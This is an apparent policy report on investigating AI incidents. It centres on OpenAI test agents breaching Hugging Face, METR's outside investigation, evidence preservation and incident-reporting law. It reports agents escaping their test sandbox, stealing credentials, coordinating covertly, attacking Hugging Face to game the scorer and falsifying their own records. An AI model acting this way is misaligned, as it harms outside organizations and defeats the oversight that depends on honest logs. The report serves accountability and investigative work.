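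The second round came on 10 October, during a government shutdown. The CDC sent layoff notices to more than 1,000 employees, including EIS officers, and withdrew about half of the notices within roughly a day. The health department said the withdrawn notices had been sent by mistake, and the EIS officers kept their jobs.

These orders do not explain most of the fall in class sizes. The class of 2024 started six months before the change of administration, and in July 2025 it was little more than half the average size of the previous two classes. Unless many of its members left in their first year, the program had already shrunk before the administration changed.

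The cuts may have discouraged applicants, even though the officers kept their jobs. The class of 2026 drew 19 percent fewer applications than the class of 2025. One year's change is weak evidence, but a scientist choosing between a two-year government fellowship and a university post would have had good reason to worry about job security.

### Which protections mattered

| | Chemical Safety Board | Cyber Safety Review Board | EIS |
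|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Program within the CDC |
| Tenure | Five-year terms for Board members | Members whom the department could dismiss at any time | Two-year fellowships |
| Own staff | 42 | Almost none | 87 officers in two classes |
| Budget | Its own, about $14 million | None of its own | Part of the CDC's |
| Position in late 2026 | Working, with two of five Board members | No sign of new members | Working, with smaller classes |

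The Chemical Safety Board's statute has been its most valuable protection, because a president who wants to close the board needs Congress to agree. An acting secretary was able to remove every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had no such statute, by memo. But the president is not forced to nominate anyone to the Chemical Safety Board, so an administration that fails to persuade Congress to defund the board can still leave its seats empty.

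Fixed terms have protected board members less than their wording suggests. In May 2025 the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Terms also create a deadline if members can't stay until a successor arrives. The NTSB's law lets them stay, but the CSB's does not, which makes its February 2027 deadline so important. Adding that provision to the CSB's law would require no spending.

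Having career staff made the clearest practical difference to whether a body could work without all its board members. The CSB could begin work at Longview with three empty Board seats because career investigators do its fieldwork. The Cyber Safety Review Board's part-time members did the investigating, so the Salt Typhoon review stopped when they left.

A separate budget makes the CSB an easy target, since cutting one budget line can abolish it, but it also lets the public see and debate the proposed cut. The EIS, by contrast, lost nearly half its annual intake with little public debate. The CSB has asked for funds it can spend over two years, because Congress often passes the full budget months late and recruitment can be slow. One of the investigators it hired in fiscal 2025 took 161 days to recruit.

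The CSB has also issued more than 1,000 recommendations and built a public following, with over 70 million views of its accident videos. This probably helped when the House committee reversed the cut, though 11 recent deaths in one committee member's district probably helped more. The Cyber Safety Review Board had also published a well-known report, but its members still lost their jobs. A good record seems to help only when someone outside the administration has a vote on whether the body continues.

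### Waste and capture

The argument against a small permanent body is that it will waste money in quiet years or grow too close to the companies it depends on for information. The CSB's history supports the concern about waste. In fiscal 2015 it spent $11 million and investigated one fatal accident. It still had to pay for lawyers, accountants, computer staff and a Board. A bad chairman could also do far more damage there than at a large agency.

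These problems were fixable. An inspector general described them publicly, the leadership changed, and the CSB finished its old cases on a budget that grew by only a few million dollars. A small unit can avoid some overhead by buying payroll, accounting and travel services from larger agencies, as the CSB does.

To pay for itself, the CSB would have to prevent only one accident every half-century as costly as the 2019 explosion at a Philadelphia refinery. The refinery's owners lost an estimated $750 million, which would fund the agency for 52 years at $14.4 million a year. Nobody can show which accidents the CSB's recommendations have prevented. The agency reports that it has closed 88 percent of its recommendations, but this figure is of limited use because the CSB can close a recommendation that the recipient refused.

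The risk of capture is harder to dismiss. Investigators who deal with the same few companies for years may come to share their assumptions, and some will hope to work for them. The CSB's record is limited evidence against this. It has continued to publish reports critical of large chemical companies, and in 2026, while the administration was trying to close it, it called the administration's plan to relax chemical safety rules "a significant step backwards".

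A part-time board has the same problem, because its industry members already work for a company. With permanent staff, the government can at least forbid investigators to own shares in the companies, make them wait before taking a job with one, and have an outside inspector general review their cases. These rules would matter more for AI than for chemicals, since a few developers build the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them.

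## Who investigated the AI incidents of 2026

The best-documented AI incident of 2026 is the July breach of Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Both companies investigated it themselves, and OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' behavior for six days. The researchers published detailed findings within a month. But OpenAI chose the dates they could cover, agreed to only seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report.

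### Two investigations of one attack

On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production systems earlier that week and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face brought in outside forensic experts and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

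OpenAI had the missing information, and explains in its technical report that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the test in an environment that was supposed to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got around that restriction through Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

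OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the breach on 17 July, as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. They did not yet connect the activity with Hugging Face.

On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

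The companies worked out who was responsible within a day of comparing evidence. They might have done so sooner if someone outside the companies had known about both cases. On 5 July OpenAI had dealt with a serious compromise of its own systems by agents taking the same test. An official who had received a report of that compromise and then read Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July would have had good reason to ask whether the two were connected.

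### Early warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June an alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to communicate and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

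On 5 July, after Artifactory crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the system offline that day, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The next day it reported the software flaw to JFrog, which develops Artifactory. OpenAI resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and on 8 July agents found another way onto the internet.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

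OpenAI also estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans at length. But in June staff received an alert, identified the cause and let the test continue, so an earlier alert in July would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

### What OpenAI gave the outside investigators

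In late July METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, called on developers to log incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, METR wanted independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases, or at least review them. OpenAI agreed to give METR access on 29 July, nine days after linking its own agents to the breach.

The resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the investigators' access in detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, worked on the case under contract to METR. OpenAI planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice.

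| Visit | Agent transcripts | Message-board data | State of the investigation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | About 150,000 entries, then all 1.2 million late on the last day | The investigators could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million entries | They found that their transcripts covered only a minority of the attack |
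| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million entries | They had most of the relevant activity |

Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning in full, and many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that AI models process. The agents had improvised the message board inside Artifactory.

During the second visit, the investigators checked how much of the attack their transcripts covered. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the agent that wrote the message for only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger version of the check and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a final check, the investigators attributed 99 of 100 messages to agents in the enlarged set.

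The additional transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified entries in their own records, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. At least 96 transcripts contained such entries, though all the examples the investigators found were small tests.

OpenAI also gave the investigators free computing credits. They estimate that they used about $400,000 worth to analyze the data with AI models, which is about a third more than the NTSB spent on the Air India crash in fiscal 2025. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

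The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had locked the model away after the breach and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Although this was a reasonable precaution, it meant the investigators could study what the agents had done but not whether different instructions would have prevented it.

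The three investigators could not read all the transcripts in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Its analysis also tended to reflect the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have.

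### What they could ask and publish

Six of the agreed questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed for investigations of this kind. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked the investigators to add a question about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed.

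OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July. It said agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. These dates are defensible for a study of the attack, but they leave out the warnings in May and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

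Even within the chosen dates, the agreement did not allow the investigators to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs, so they could not examine the decision to let the test continue on 27 June. An NTSB human performance specialist would want to know what the person on call understood, whether that person had the authority to stop a test, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been.

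The agreement also excluded three topics from METR's earlier proposal:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behavior had arisen in training and how to correct it
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances

These are the questions that matter most to other developers, who need to know whether their own models might do the same.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. It also commented on the drafts' structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators kept one useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report that, apart from the deletions they note, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

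Wijk and colleagues took no payment and stand by their conclusions. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. Cotra was blunt after publication, calling the breach "a major warning shot" in a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence. But readers cannot tell which passages would have been harsher if the investigators had not depended on the company's goodwill for access to the next case.

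### What the investigators found and could not determine

OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents apart, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them, and no agent tried to alert a human.

The investigation also corrected the early explanation of the agents' motive. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Fortune (2026) had reported in late July that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. Of the 100 agents the investigators examined from the attack's busiest hour, about 60 percent were mainly interested in the scorer and about 30 percent in solutions or other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted the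 agents, and the investigators did not check its work closely, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Protecting the answers better would not stop agents from trying to deceive the scorer, but a developer might do only that if it thought its agents wanted the answers. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs are impossible to break into by the required method, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. These agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

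The investigators list several things they could not establish:

- why many of the agents' runs ended at the same time early on 12 July
- whether any agent had altered its records well enough to escape notice
- whether agents had changed the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after they gained control of the system that held it
- whether a small share of the activity came from other models

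OpenAI's description of the main model also changed. On 21 July the company called it a pre-release model even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, Axios reported. In August it described an internal research prototype of comparable size that it had never intended to release. Both descriptions could be accurate, but they give different impressions of how close the model was to public use. The outside investigators could not settle the matter because their scope excluded whether the model would have contributed to later products, for example by producing training data.

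In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach lists other revisions the companies had made by mid-August and argues that dated corrections are better than silent ones. Dubach is right, and a standing investigator should also date the corrections to its early findings.

OpenAI's own report covers more events than the outsiders' report does, but it had less independent checking. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was outside their scope. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's main findings, but OpenAI had retained it as an expert to assist its lawyers, so CrowdStrike was working for the company under investigation.

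### How long other cases took

The Hugging Face case moved faster than several others from 2026. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The other cases below include an OpenAI breach of Australia's Medicare portal and two Anthropic incidents (the false tip to Philadelphia police and the visa applications). A dash means the date is not firmly established.

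| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the developer | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI; full reports on 26 August |
| Australian Medicare portal | — | — | 84 days after the breach | The same notice | — |
| Anthropic's three organizations | From April | — | — | — | 30 July |
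| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September, after 72 days | Early October | The same notice, to a city department | — |
| Visa applications | May to August | — | — | — | — |

The 84-day figure comes from the TechRadar column, so it needs confirmation from OpenAI or the Australian government.

Hugging Face's own security staff caught the intruder. OpenAI learned of its agents' role four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The Philadelphia police heard about the false tip only after Anthropic had detected it. These cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that an investigative unit should take reports from affected organizations as well as developers. A police department or a small company may notice something odd without knowing that an AI agent caused it.

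Whether a government was notified is the hardest detail to establish. In its account of the initial response to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI describes working with Hugging Face, JFrog, lawyers and security experts, but does not mention telling a government agency. Hugging Face, the victim, reported the breach to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible.

### A government tester examines its own tests

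The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate agents it was testing. It published an account of unsanctioned behavior during its cyber tests, which concerned 122 runs. Wijk and colleagues link to that account when they note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. According to Dubach, OpenAI has said that the institute's incident was separate from the Hugging Face breach.

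The institute had some advantages over METR's team. It had run the tests itself, so it presumably did not need a company's permission to examine its own records or choose which dates to study. But it had a conflict of interest like the NRC's, because any full explanation had to consider whether its own test design or supervision had contributed.

The institute deserves credit for publishing the account, since it could easily have treated the matter as internal. The account would be more convincing if someone outside the institute had reviewed the logs and tested the explanation.

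### How well voluntary investigation worked

The outside investigators worked fast, publishing 28 days after reaching their agreement with OpenAI and 44 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The NRC gives its highest-level team 45 days from activation. That team has government authority and an established procedure, while METR and OpenAI had to negotiate their arrangement during the emergency.

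They still arrived much later than a go-team would. By 29 July, OpenAI had shut down the main model and locked away its weights. It had good safety reasons to act quickly, and even if they had arrived earlier, they might not have been allowed to test the model. An agreement made before the breach could have settled how to run such a model safely under supervision.

OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' full reasoning, and attested that nothing had been deleted from the transcripts. It repeated the investigators' completeness check and told them how little of the activity their first transcripts covered. A company under legal compulsion might have given them only what the law required and sent lawyers to every interview. OpenAI also published facts that embarrassed it, including the warnings it had failed to act on and the agents' takeover of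 its own systems.

But the investigators could not insist on anything. On 3 August they sent OpenAI an optional proposal for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the data the investigators already had, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble the full set. It reversed that decision after its own check confirmed how much was missing. Otherwise, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the agents' activity and would probably have missed the falsified records.

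The power to compel evidence would also help investigators write frankly. Wijk and colleagues had to consider whether criticism would make developers less willing to let outsiders in. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this, because a company could not refuse access next time over a harsh report.

A fixed scope would have prevented other gaps. The NTSB lets an airline supply experts and comment on the facts, but does not let it exclude its maintenance department from the investigation. OpenAI was able to exclude its own safeguards and incident response. An outside body could set a standard list of questions in advance about the people, the organization and the AI system, and publish its reasons whenever it narrows that list.

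The arrangement also depended on unusual circumstances. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, reported it to law enforcement and recorded evidence that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI therefore could not have kept the incident private for long. A developer whose agent harms nobody outside the company has much less reason to invite outsiders in.

The terms that Wijk and colleagues describe also include no duty to warn others. OpenAI promptly told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory, a day after discovering the July compromise. But any developer using ExploitGym also needed to know that its impossible tasks encouraged agents to cheat and to look for a way out of the test environment. The outside investigators' findings on this appeared in a long report on 26 August, but other developers were not required to check their own tests and reply.

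## What evidence an AI investigation needs and how it is kept

The outside investigators at OpenAI worked mainly from transcripts, and some of the agents had falsified theirs. A crash investigator can compare a flight recorder with the wreckage. An AI investigator also needs a second source, but most possible sources are computer files that a company may delete on a schedule or destroy while stopping the incident.

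### What replaces wreckage and flight recorders

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups. System factors, such as training, stay the same from one task to the next. Contextual factors are specific to a task, such as a faulty tool or a web page containing a hidden command. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. These errors come immediately before the harm, but system and contextual factors make them more likely.

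Investigators need different records to test each kind of explanation.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | Which model acted; investigators also need it for replay | Further training overwrites the saved copy, or the developer retires the model |
| System instructions (the developer's standing directions) and the code linking the model to its tools | What the developer told the agent, and whether faulty code caused the action | Staff edit them to fix the problem and keep no old version |
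| Transcripts and recorded reasoning | What the agent read, planned and did, in order | The company deletes them for privacy or to save storage, or an agent alters them |
| Tool calls, including blocked ones | What the agent attempted as well as what it achieved | The software records only successful calls or summaries |
| Network and credential logs | Which systems the agent reached, and whose access it used | The retention period ends |
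| Test environment | Whether the task was possible, and how the agent could get out | Temporary cloud machines shut down, or staff rebuild them |
| Training history | Whether training rewarded similar behavior | The developer discards intermediate copies of the model and old training transcripts |
| Staff decisions | Who saw a warning, what they understood and why they continued | Chat messages expire and memories fade |

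A model's system instructions can change how investigators interpret all the other evidence. When Anthropic's models breached three organizations during tests, their instructions described an offline simulation, according to TechRadar. The machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Anthropic's testing partner. An investigator who had only the network logs would see a deliberate attack on a real company. The instructions would show that the model had reason to think the target was imaginary, and messages between Anthropic and its partner could explain the mistake.

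Saving the model alone may not be enough to reproduce the problem either. Ezell and colleagues recount that in May 2025, a change to the system instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it raise a political topic in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had saved the model but not that version of its instructions would probably have found nothing wrong.

Credential logs matter most when an agent moves between systems. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that agents at Hugging Face obtained credentials for cloud services, private networks, code repositories and a staff messaging service. Each service may keep its own log and retain it for a different length of time.

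Companies tend to publish less about their employees' decisions than about their software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report contains almost none of its employees' reasoning. Investigators can use an alert log to establish that someone at OpenAI saw the June warning, but they need messages and interviews to learn why it did not seem urgent.

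A standard incident report cannot replace these records. Dixon and Frase (2025), in *AI Incidents*, recommend that reports include general documents about the model, the wider system and the data. These help an investigator start, but they may describe a different version from the one that acted. Dixon and Frase also expect some facts to emerge only through further investigation.

### How quickly the evidence disappears

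Cloud machines can be the first evidence lost. A compromised machine may disappear within minutes, according to The Hacker News' *How Modern SOC Teams Use AI and Context to Investigate Cloud Breaches* (2026). That article advertises a webinar, but many companies do automatically delete temporary machines when a job ends. A disk copy made before deletion misses anything held only in memory, such as a running program or a decrypted password.

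Developers have a reason to overwrite old checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, because they take up a lot of storage. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs 2 terabytes, and a checkpoint from which training can resume is several times larger. If an incident happens during training, the next update changes the model, and the version involved may then exist only in a checkpoint due for deletion.

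Logs usually last longer, but AI incidents have taken months to come to light. TechRadar gives 90 days as a typical retention period. Anthropic detected the false police tip after 72 days, when a 90-day log would have been 18 days from deletion. When OpenAI notified the Australian government of the Medicare breach, the government's 90-day logs would have been six days from deletion. Google took about four months to confirm its Gemini model's breach of three companies, and by then the companies' 90-day logs could have been gone for a month.

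US civilian agencies must keep logs for longer, searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). Six months would have covered all three cases. CISA also warns that a log can be useless if it arrives late, has unreliable timestamps or contains only summaries. It recommends storing some records so that nobody can change them.

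Containment can destroy evidence within seconds. Ending a program clears its memory, and rebuilding a machine erases its disk. But leaving an agent running to preserve evidence may let it harm more people or alter the records, as agents may have done with the message board at OpenAI.

### The first day

The developer's own staff have to do most of the early preservation because an outside team will not arrive within the first hour. Saul (2026), who manages Amazon Web Services' incident response team for customers, advises organizations to list their agents' credentials, map where data flows and decide what they can isolate before anything goes wrong. With that preparation, staff could work in this order:

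1. Suspend automatic deletion of logs, checkpoints, cloud machines and staff messages. This takes little effort and allows more time for the other steps.
2. Cut the agent's outside connections, revoke its credentials and pause its machines without deleting them. If pausing fails while the agent is causing harm, shut it down.
3. Copy the memory of the paused machines, then their disks.
4. Move copies of transcripts, tool calls, and network and credential logs to storage that the agent cannot reach. Calculate a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) for each copy.
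5. Save the exact model, its settings, its system instructions and the code around it.
6. Save the test environment and everything the agent read from outside, including web pages, which their owners may edit at any time.
7. Ask cloud providers, testing partners and affected organizations to keep their own records.
8. Have each person who handled an alert write a separate account before they discuss it as a group.

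Several people can work on these steps at once. The request to outsiders should go out early if their logs are about to expire. The saved web pages are especially important for deciding whether an event was a control incident, because a hidden command on one of them could mean that an attacker directed the agent.

Investigators already have manuals for much of this work. NIST's *Incident Response* lists guides to preserving digital evidence, investigating cloud systems and recording who has handled each item. An AI unit would mainly need to add procedures for models, training records and agents that may interfere with their own logs.

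### The ten federal practices

NIST, the NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance in October 2026 that contains ten practices in five stages. This table draws on the account in the National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Main measures that affect the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Organizational readiness | Send network traffic through a monitored gateway; use single-use machines; hold drills; bring in outside auditors |
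| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Protection of the monitors | Record activity in the model, its surrounding software, the host machine and the network; keep agents away from the logs |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Shutdown | Preserve models, checkpoints, environments, logs and rejected tool calls; check similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Containment before restarting | Rebuild from verified copies; test whether new controls would have caught the incident; write an after-action report |
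| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with affected organizations; explain the agent's actions |

The fifth practice calls for time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that are complete enough to reconstruct an agent's actions and reasoning, which covers most of what an investigator would want. The agencies also want developers to have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. An agent that keeps working without a monitor may leave investigators no reliable record.

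Some of the practices conflict. Single-use machines limit what an agent can leave behind, but evidence is lost when they are deleted unless staff copy them first. Developers need to preserve models and environments only as far as the investigation requires, but nobody knows on the first day what it will require. A fixed minimum, such as everything from the 30 days before detection, would be safer.

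TechRadar's columnist objects that the monitoring practice leaves out the identity systems that issue and check an agent's credentials. The objection is sound because the organization that the agent entered often owns these systems' records, which gives the agent and its developer less opportunity to alter them.

### What NIST's workshop found

More than 400 people attended NIST's workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. Participants identified several problems that the October practices only partly address, according to ExecutiveGov:

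- Conventional security tools may miss changes in a model's behavior or commands hidden in what it reads.
- Isolating one machine may not stop an agent that has access to several services.
- AI systems can respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce.
- Model providers, cloud companies and resellers may each hold part of the evidence.

They recommended recording more of what happens while a model reasons, and writing evidence duties and audit rights into contracts. A contract can help the customer that signed it, but not an outsider like Hugging Face, which was not a party to OpenAI's test.

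MeriTalk reported that participants also saw a conflict between preserving evidence and protecting privacy. A transcript may contain a customer's medical history or a company's source code. One solution is to seal the full record immediately and let investigators open only the parts they need. NIST plans to examine logging and forensic evidence further, but it has set no deadlines.

### Reconstructing what happened

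Investigators start with a timeline that combines records from independent systems. Suppose an agent's transcript records a web request at 14:02:55 and the receiving website records it at 14:03:10. If the times for other requests also differ by 15 seconds, one clock is probably wrong and investigators can correct for it. If the times differ only for this request, someone may have altered an entry.

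Comparing the transcript with the host machine's log can also expose a false tool call, since the log may record a different command. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the timestamps for the agents' message board, and they warn that some may be slightly wrong. They also took "PHASEONE" at first to be a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

Investigators next run the saved model in a copy of the environment, with imitation websites in place of the real ones. They can begin at the start of the task or just before the decisive action. Starting later takes less compute, but it cannot show how often the agent would have reached that point. The copy needs strong isolation because an agent that has escaped one test may escape another.

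Investigators need many replays because the software usually chooses each word at random from several likely ones. An early difference can lead two runs to entirely different results.

### Three recurrences in 60 replays

Suppose an agent being tested finds a practice form broken and submits the real one, as in the State Department case. Investigators replay the task 60 times from the beginning, and the agent submits the real form in three of those runs.

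Rate = 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05, or 5 percent

The usual textbook formula for a 95% interval works badly with so few events. Here it would give a lower limit below zero. Wilson's formula avoids this. With *p* as the observed rate, *n* as the number of replays and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval:

Interval = [*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

This gives 0.077 ± 0.060, or 1.7 to 13.7 percent. If investigators repeated the exercise many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. For 1,200 agents acting independently, this range would mean about 21 to 164 submissions.

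The three recurrences prove that the saved model can do this in the copied environment. If investigators have checked that the copy contains no hidden commands, the recurrences also show that the behavior does not require an attacker. An attacker may still have been involved in the original incident, and the agent may have acted for a different reason then. The 5 percent rate applies only to this task in this copy and would probably differ for customers using the model for other work.

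The interval also covers only chance variation. If the copy differs from the original environment in some important way, all 60 replays share the error, and running 600 would not correct it.

Zero recurrences in 60 replays would not have cleared the model, because a true recurrence rate of 1 percent would still produce that result about 55 percent of the time.

### Testing rival explanations

To find the cause, investigators change one condition at a time and compare the rates.

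| Possible explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The broken page led the agent to look elsewhere | Repair the practice page | The behavior stops or becomes rarer |
| The instructions put too much weight on finishing | State that the agent may report failure | The behavior becomes rarer |
| A web page contained a hidden command | Restore the original page, then remove the suspicious text | The behavior occurs mainly with the text present |
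| Faulty code redirected the form | Send the same recorded tool call without running the model | The form still goes to the real site |

Suppose the agent never submits the real form in 60 replays with the practice page repaired. Three recurrences against zero would be weak evidence that the repair made a difference. If it made none, all three would still fall in the unrepaired group by chance about 12 percent of the time. With 120 replays of each version and a result of six against zero, that chance would be about 1.5 percent.

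Testing one change at a time can miss causes that work only in combination. Ezell and colleagues describe an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI suspected that several training changes had together caused the problem, though each had looked beneficial on its own.

Questions about training take much longer to answer. METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. For deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the data and observing how the resulting model behaves. It says a full investigation could take weeks or months. A rapid-response team should therefore preserve the training records on the first day, even if specialists do not analyze them until much later.

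### The limits of reasoning records and replay

An agent's recorded reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not show why the agent acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalized a model for reasoning about cheating. Strong pressure of this kind can teach a model to hide its intentions while still misbehaving. Investigators therefore need to know whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning. They can also remove a stated reason from the transcript and replay the next step repeatedly. If the agent acts the same way just as often, that reason probably mattered little.

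Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that it is difficult to infer the underlying causes of a model's behavior from what is visible. Uncertainty about the cause has practical consequences. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that an organization that cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend far more of its systems than necessary.

Using AI to analyze the evidence adds another source of error. The October practices call for people to verify key facts and for models from a different family to cross-check them. The Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, so their method did not fully meet that later standard. CISA's rule for logs is sensible here too. Under that rule, according to Help Net Security, an AI system's output counts as derived from the evidence, never as the authoritative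 record.

Model weights can seldom leave the developer's premises because of the risk of theft, so investigators will usually have to run their tests there and watch the developer's staff load the model. They can compare its hash with the one recorded on the first day, though this will not help if staff saved the wrong version. They can also give the model the original transcript and measure the probability it assigns to each word. The version that wrote the text should usually assign it a higher probability than another version would.

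Replay also needs the same specialized computers that the developer uses to train models and serve customers. Sixty replays of one agent may be practical, but about 1,200 agents used the message board from which the Hugging Face attack grew, and replaying all of them 60 times would require 72,000 agent runs. Investigators could replay a small group instead, but they might miss behavior that appears only in a large one. Nine of the 30 agents in Wijk and colleagues' random sample had received work that began with assignments from a single coordinating agent, and a replay without that coordinator might have gone very differently.

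## Legal powers and the proposals for an AI investigation body

An investigator who has to test a model on the developer's own computers needs the developer's permission or a legal right of access. California, New York and the European Union require developers to report some AI incidents, but none of their laws automatically triggers an independent investigation. Four bills in Congress would go further. Two would create an investigation board, and one of those, from Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts, would let the board issue subpoenas.

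### What developers already have to report

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour limit for reporting when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

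The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can also demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of a model, which is the closest any of these laws comes to an investigator's right of access.

OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. But the EU rules do not require an outside investigation of an incident, and developers do not have to routinely share its lessons with the rest of the industry.

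California officials said the same breach did not meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report. The likely reason is the way SB 53 defines a critical safety incident:

- access to a model's weights without authorization, or theft of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
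- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
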